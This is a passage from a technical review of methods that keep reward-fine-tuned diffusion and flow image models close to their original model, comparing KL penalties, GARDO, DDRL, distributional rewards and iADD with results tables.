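Fan and colleagues also left one term out of the penalty's gradient to save computation. The remaining part pulls the two velocities together at the noisy images the model visits. The omitted term would have steered the model away from noisy images where the velocities differ most.

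Adding up the steps gives the drift of the whole trajectory, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trajectories}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{images}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{trajectories}\mid\text{image})\big]$$

The last term can't be negative, so if the trajectories have drifted little, the finished images have drifted little too. But the trajectories can drift much more than the images, so the penalty can discourage harmless changes to the path. In the earlier toy chain, the picture is the sum of ten random draws. If training shifts the first draw up by $\theta$ and the second down by $\theta$, the sum keeps exactly the same distribution, but the penalty is $\theta^2$. If training shifts only the first draw, the penalty is $\theta^2/2$, although the sum has drifted by only $\theta^2/20$.

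A result in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this less serious in theory. The ideal model changes how often each finished image appears but not the link between an image and its noisy versions, so the last term is zero. However, this requires either freedom to change the starting noise or a sampler random enough that the finished image doesn't depend on that noise, and Flow-GRPO has neither. Real training also stops well short of the ideal, so some of the penalty probably does come from harmless changes.

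### Is the penalty just early stopping?

In theory, a KL penalty should work at least as well as stopping training early. The model that best optimises the penalised objective has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any model with the same average score, because a closer model with that score would do better on the objective. Early stopping therefore can't produce a closer model with the same score. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee good images, so an experiment is needed to test whether the penalty works as well in practice.

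The most useful test is a sweep of penalty strengths by Passaro and colleagues. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM (Reinforce Adjoint Matching), a forward-process method from 2026. RAM trains the model's velocity towards a target that combines a push towards high-scoring images with a pull, of strength $\beta$, back to the frozen original. From each run, they took the first saved model that reached a given reward, which kept any drift after the score levelled off out of the comparison.

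Passaro and colleagues compared 64 images per prompt with 64 from the original model. In the table, drift is the FID between these two sets, and variety is the average distance between a model's own images under DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. A dash means they did not report that setting.

| $\beta$ | Drift at GenEval 0.95 | Variety | Drift at text accuracy 0.96 | Variety |
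|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 0.163 | – | – |
| 2 | 117 | 0.170 | 219 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 113 | 0.184 | Some runs fell short | – |
| 4 | Some runs fell short | – | 138 | 0.185 |
| 5 | – | – | 137 | 0.192 |
| 6 | – | – | Some runs fell short | – |

The penalty does more than act as early stopping, which would leave models with the same reward equally far from the original. At the same reward on text rendering, the model with $\beta=5$ had drifted 38% less than the one with $\beta=2$, and its images were 50% more varied. These differences are far larger than the variation between the three random seeds. On GenEval the differences are in the same direction but closer to the noise. Training on text rendering took twice as long with the stronger penalty, so the better quality required more time but not a lower reward.

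Strengthening the penalty improves the trade-off at first, but beyond a certain point it only lowers the reward. On text rendering, raising $\beta$ from 4 to 5 changed little, and at 6 the runs no longer reliably reached the target.

### What the penalty costs

Penalizing the model for moving away from the original slows learning. Developers often train for a fixed number of steps, and in that case the slower learning lowers the final reward. In *GARDO*, 2,000 steps of training raised the GenEval score to 0.94 without a penalty, but only to 0.81 with a penalty coefficient of 0.01.

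The right coefficient also depends on the model. Jena and colleagues tried eight values on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on the larger SDXL, which share the same basic architecture. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL gave high-quality images at a coefficient of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. A developer has to repeat the search for each new model, at 256 GPU-hours per scorer. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used more than 15% of about a million GPU-hours to tune the settings of rival methods, including the penalty, on large video models.

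Staying close to the original model should also make it harder to learn things the original can't do. *GARDO* tests this by training on prompts that ask for one to nine objects, then asking for ten or eleven. The table shows counting accuracy after 2,000 steps.

| Model | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Penalty of 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
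| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The strong penalty did hold the model back on the larger numbers. The weaker one lowered the score by 21 points on the numbers in training but barely lowered it on ten and eleven, so a moderate penalty need not prevent a model from learning things the original could not do. Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem differently, by keeping the model close to the original's guided predictions.

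Jena and colleagues object above all that the penalty applies to the whole trajectory. They argue that regularisation should be strong at the early steps, to protect variety, and weak at the late ones, to let the model learn the preferred finish. Their remedy, annealed importance guidance, needs no extra training. It mixes the two models' predictions while making the picture:

$$v = \gamma(t)\,v_{\text{ref}} + (1-\gamma(t))\,v_\theta$$

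The weight $\gamma$ on the original model falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the clean image, so the original model determines the composition and the trained model finishes the image. The user can adjust the schedule for each image, but every step that mixes the two models requires running both.

Jena and colleagues compared annealed guidance with the KL penalty and with LoRA scaling, which shrinks the weight changes made in training by a fixed factor. They show that, under some assumptions, LoRA scaling is equivalent to a penalty on those weight changes. For both models, annealed guidance gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than either alternative. LoRA scaling came close on FID but covered less of the original model's range of images. It takes little compute to choose a point between the original and the trained model with LoRA scaling, but doing so doesn't improve the trade-off.

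The result may not extend to rewards like GenEval. Jena and colleagues trained with DRaFT, backpropagating PickScore or HPSv2 through only the last denoising step. Much of what this training teaches is probably style and finish, which survive when the original model handles the early steps. A model that has learned to put a cup to the left of a book would presumably lose some of that skill if the original model handled those steps.

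### Penalising only suspicious images

*GARDO* (December 2025) starts from the observation that an image needs a penalty only if the scorer overrates it. Nobody knows which images those are, so the method looks for disagreement between scorers. It ranks every image in a batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor. Its measure of suspicion is

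$$U(x) = w(x) - \tfrac12\big(w_1(x)+w_2(x)\big)$$

where each $w$ is the share of other images that $x$ beats on one scorer. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers gets $0.95-0.25=0.70$. At the start, only the 10% of images with the highest values incur the KL penalty. This share grows by a tenth when average suspicion rises above its recent range and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below.

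The second part of the method replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the drift passes a threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. The third part rewards variety by multiplying the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in the group, as measured by the vision network DINOv3. The advantage of below-average images is unchanged, so the model can't gain by making strange but bad pictures. Typical distances between images of one prompt are around 0.2, so the formula as written shrinks every positive advantage, though it shrinks those of unusual images less. The researchers nevertheless describe this as amplifying the advantage of unusual images.

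The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO as the training algorithm. Variety is the average cosine distance times 100.

| Training | Task score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | GenEval 0.63, text 0.58 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, penalty of 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
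| GenEval, GARDO without the variety part | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, penalty of 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

At about the same task score, GARDO clearly beats training without a penalty. HPSv3 is the fairest quality measure in the table because GARDO uses ImageReward to help choose which images to penalise. With GARDO, HPSv3 on GenEval still falls from 9.70 to 9.27, so the method reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. GARDO is also the only version in the table whose images are more varied than the original model's.

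The comparison between GARDO and an ordinary penalty is less clear, because the models with an ordinary penalty had much lower task scores after the same number of steps. With longer training, they might have caught up without losing quality, as in the runs by Liu and colleagues. The supplement has a better test, which uses DiffusionNFT as the algorithm. The model with an ordinary penalty reached 0.90 on GenEval after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.0, while GARDO reached 0.95 after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.2. In this test, GARDO improved the trade-off between task score and quality as well as the speed of training. It also had slightly more variety, but both models scored around 14 on that measure, far below the original model's 21.8.

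None of these runs separates the effect of penalising only suspicious images from the effect of changing the reference. Changing the reference also removes the limit on total drift, as the analysis by Zhu and colleagues implies, and nothing else in the method would stop a slow decline in other scores. When the text run continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell slowly from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60.

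A much simpler change, no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation, also helped a little. In a text run without a penalty, it raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and variety from 18.2 to 19.4, while text accuracy fell by only 0.01.

### Anchoring to data

Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to the images used to compute the penalty. The usual penalty compares the model in training with the original on noisy images generated by the model in training. As that model drifts, it generates noisy images that were rare in the original's pretraining, and the original's predictions for them are unreliable. In one video run with a strong penalty of 0.1, the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in the videos later.

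Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from a fixed collection of images or videos to the model. Up to a constant, this is the ordinary pretraining loss on that collection. Training therefore combines a policy gradient on the model's own outputs with continued pretraining on fixed data. The data can be real, or the original model can generate it in advance. Either way, the original model doesn't have to stay in memory.

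The reversed divergence should resist collapse more strongly than the usual one, because it keeps growing as an option disappears. Suppose the original model puts the cat on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the trained model puts it on the right only 1% of the time. The usual divergence is 0.64 and the reversed one is 1.61. If the share on the right falls to 0.01%, the usual divergence rises only to 0.69, while the reversed one rises to 3.9.

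Ye and colleagues prove that a version of their objective has the same form of optimal solution as an objective with the usual penalty, except that the data distribution replaces the original model. The proof requires a particular exponential transformation of the reward, which they omit in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm they ran, and the evidence for that algorithm comes from their experiments.

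Ye and colleagues trained two sizes of Cosmos2.5, a video model, on two rewards. Fifteen researchers then compared pairs of videos, casting about 9,600 blind votes. After 256 training iterations with DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO, voters preferred the original model's videos, and changing Flow-GRPO's penalty a hundredfold did not prevent this. The main comparison therefore stopped at 128 iterations. At that point, voters preferred DDRL's videos in all eight combinations of model, reward and type of prompt. On the smaller model, DanceGRPO reached a higher reward than DDRL (0.72 against 0.60 for videos made from text), but the part of its reward that measures how well videos follow the prompt had dropped by 16%.

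The main video comparison has no run that continues pretraining on the data without reinforcement learning, so some of the preference could come from the data. The smaller image test, in which Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering, avoids this problem because the fixed data were the original model's own images. The last column is the share of comparisons that each model won against DDRL, minus the share it lost.

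| Method | Text accuracy | CLIP score | ImageReward | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.57 | 0.321 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.85 | 0.309 | 0.80 | −53 points |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.85 | 0.313 | 1.03 | −22 points |
| DDRL | 0.82 | 0.320 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL gave up two points of text accuracy but kept its other scores at the original model's level, while the other two methods simplified the pictures around large central captions. The rewards are not equal, but they are close enough to suggest that DDRL makes a better trade-off. The methods also differed in their use of guidance and number of denoising steps, so the direction of the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

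Ye and colleagues also offer rising pretraining loss as a warning sign that takes little compute to check. When a model's loss had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked.

### Scoring the whole set of images

In October 2026, Passaro and colleagues proposed Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), which turn a measure of a whole set of images into a score for each image. The measure they choose is how far the current model's images differ from the original's. They calculate how this difference would change if the model made a given image slightly more often. An image that would reduce the difference gets a bonus, and one that would increase it gets a deduction. Training multiplies this score by a coefficient and adds it to the image's advantage, while keeping the ordinary velocity penalty.

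The simplest version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistical distance between two samples. An image's extra reward is its average distance from the trained model's other images minus its average distance from the original model's images. Suppose one number describes each image, such as a zebra's horizontal position. The original model's images have the zebra at 0, 4 and 8. The trained model makes four images, three with the zebra at 8 and one with it at 4.

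| Zebra's position | Average distance from the other three | Average distance from the original's | Extra reward | After subtracting the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (three pictures) | 1.33 | 4.00 | −2.67 | −1.0 |
| 4 (one picture) | 4.00 | 2.67 | +1.33 | +3.0 |

The picture that differs from the rest gets the bonus. If a nonsensical picture at 20 replaces it, the new picture is 12 away from the others but 16 away from the original model's, so its extra reward is −4, compared with 0 for the three at 8. Rewarding distance from the other pictures discourages collapse, while subtracting distance from the original model's picture discourages strange results.

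The actual method measures distances between latents and uses eight reference images per prompt. A second version computes the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, on features from three pretrained networks. A third uses DreamSim distances and only pushes images apart.

The table compares each version with RAM at its most favourable penalty strength, again using the first saved model to reach each reward.

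| Method | Drift at GenEval 0.96 | Variety | Drift at text accuracy 0.96 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| DFR, MMD | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| DFR, Fréchet | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

Passaro and colleagues report up to 29% more variety and up to 12% less drift than baselines with a tuned KL penalty. The 29% comes from the DreamSim version on GenEval, and the 12% from the Fréchet version on text rendering, with drift measured by another network, DINOv2. Both versions train on something close to what the test measures. The MMD version doesn't, and it still gave 13% more variety and 8% less drift on GenEval. On text rendering, it gave 9% less drift, but the gain in variety was within the noise.

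This is strong evidence of an improved trade-off, because the rewards match, the baseline had a tuned penalty and each setting was run with three seeds. The method added 3–9% overhead per training step. Even the most varied GenEval model recovered only about 40% of the variety that RAM had lost. ImageReward and PickScore were about the same as for RAM, so the method improved variety and closeness to the original model, but not the quality of single pictures. Staying close to the original also preserves its biases, as Passaro and colleagues acknowledge.

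One comparison of published methods used a single saved model for each, taken at a GenEval score of 0.95. Flow-GRPO, the trajectory-based method, had damaged the distribution least, with a drift of 114 and a variety of 0.155, compared with 144 and 0.109 for DiffusionNFT and 159 and 0.095 for AWM. A likely reason is that Flow-GRPO's penalty holds the model to the frozen original, while DiffusionNFT's code has only a very weak pull towards it and AWM's main experiments use a moving average as the anchor.

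### Better trade-offs without an anchor

Some changes to training preserve variety without any reference model. Gupta and colleagues trained on aesthetic scores with LOOP, a version of PPO that compares several images of the same prompt. PPO gave the least variety on all four animal prompts they examined. Using more images per prompt in LOOP increased both the reward and the variety. Larger groups make the updates less noisy, so some of the loss of variety under PPO may have come from noise instead of the reward, though four prompts and one scorer are weak evidence for this.

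In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) vary which denoising steps they train. They begin with 5 of the 20 steps, favouring the early ones, and add five more in each of three later stages. While generating images for training, they also drop unpromising partial images and duplicate promising ones every five steps. They argue that training fewer steps gives the model fewer ways to turn different starting noises into similar pictures. When they tested this with DDPO, training any 5 steps instead of all 20 preserved more variety at a comparable reward.

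The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts about animals doing human activities, with the CLIP score as the reward. The Inception Score is high when a classifier labels the images confidently and sorts them into many classes. Its minimum is 1. LPIPS again measures variety, here among images generated from the same prompt. The last column gives the rate of high-scoring images on prompts that were hard for the original model.

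| Method | CLIP score | Inception Score | LPIPS | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed guidance | 0.353 | 1.315 | 0.753 | 18% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 | 62% |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 | 78% |
| iADD with group averages | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 | 88% |

The version that uses group averages, as GRPO does, beats DanceGRPO on all four measures, so it does more than trade one measure for another. The differences in variety are small, though, and the table contains no independent measure of image quality. In a separate blind test, 40 raters chose iADD's images more often than DDPO's.

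Annealed guidance leaves the early denoising steps to the original model, while iADD trains those steps first. On these prompts, annealed guidance kept the highest Inception Score but rarely succeeded where the original model had struggled. For example, the original model seldom produces the composition needed to show a dog washing dishes. Leaving the early steps to the original model suits a reward for style, but training for a content reward requires changing them.
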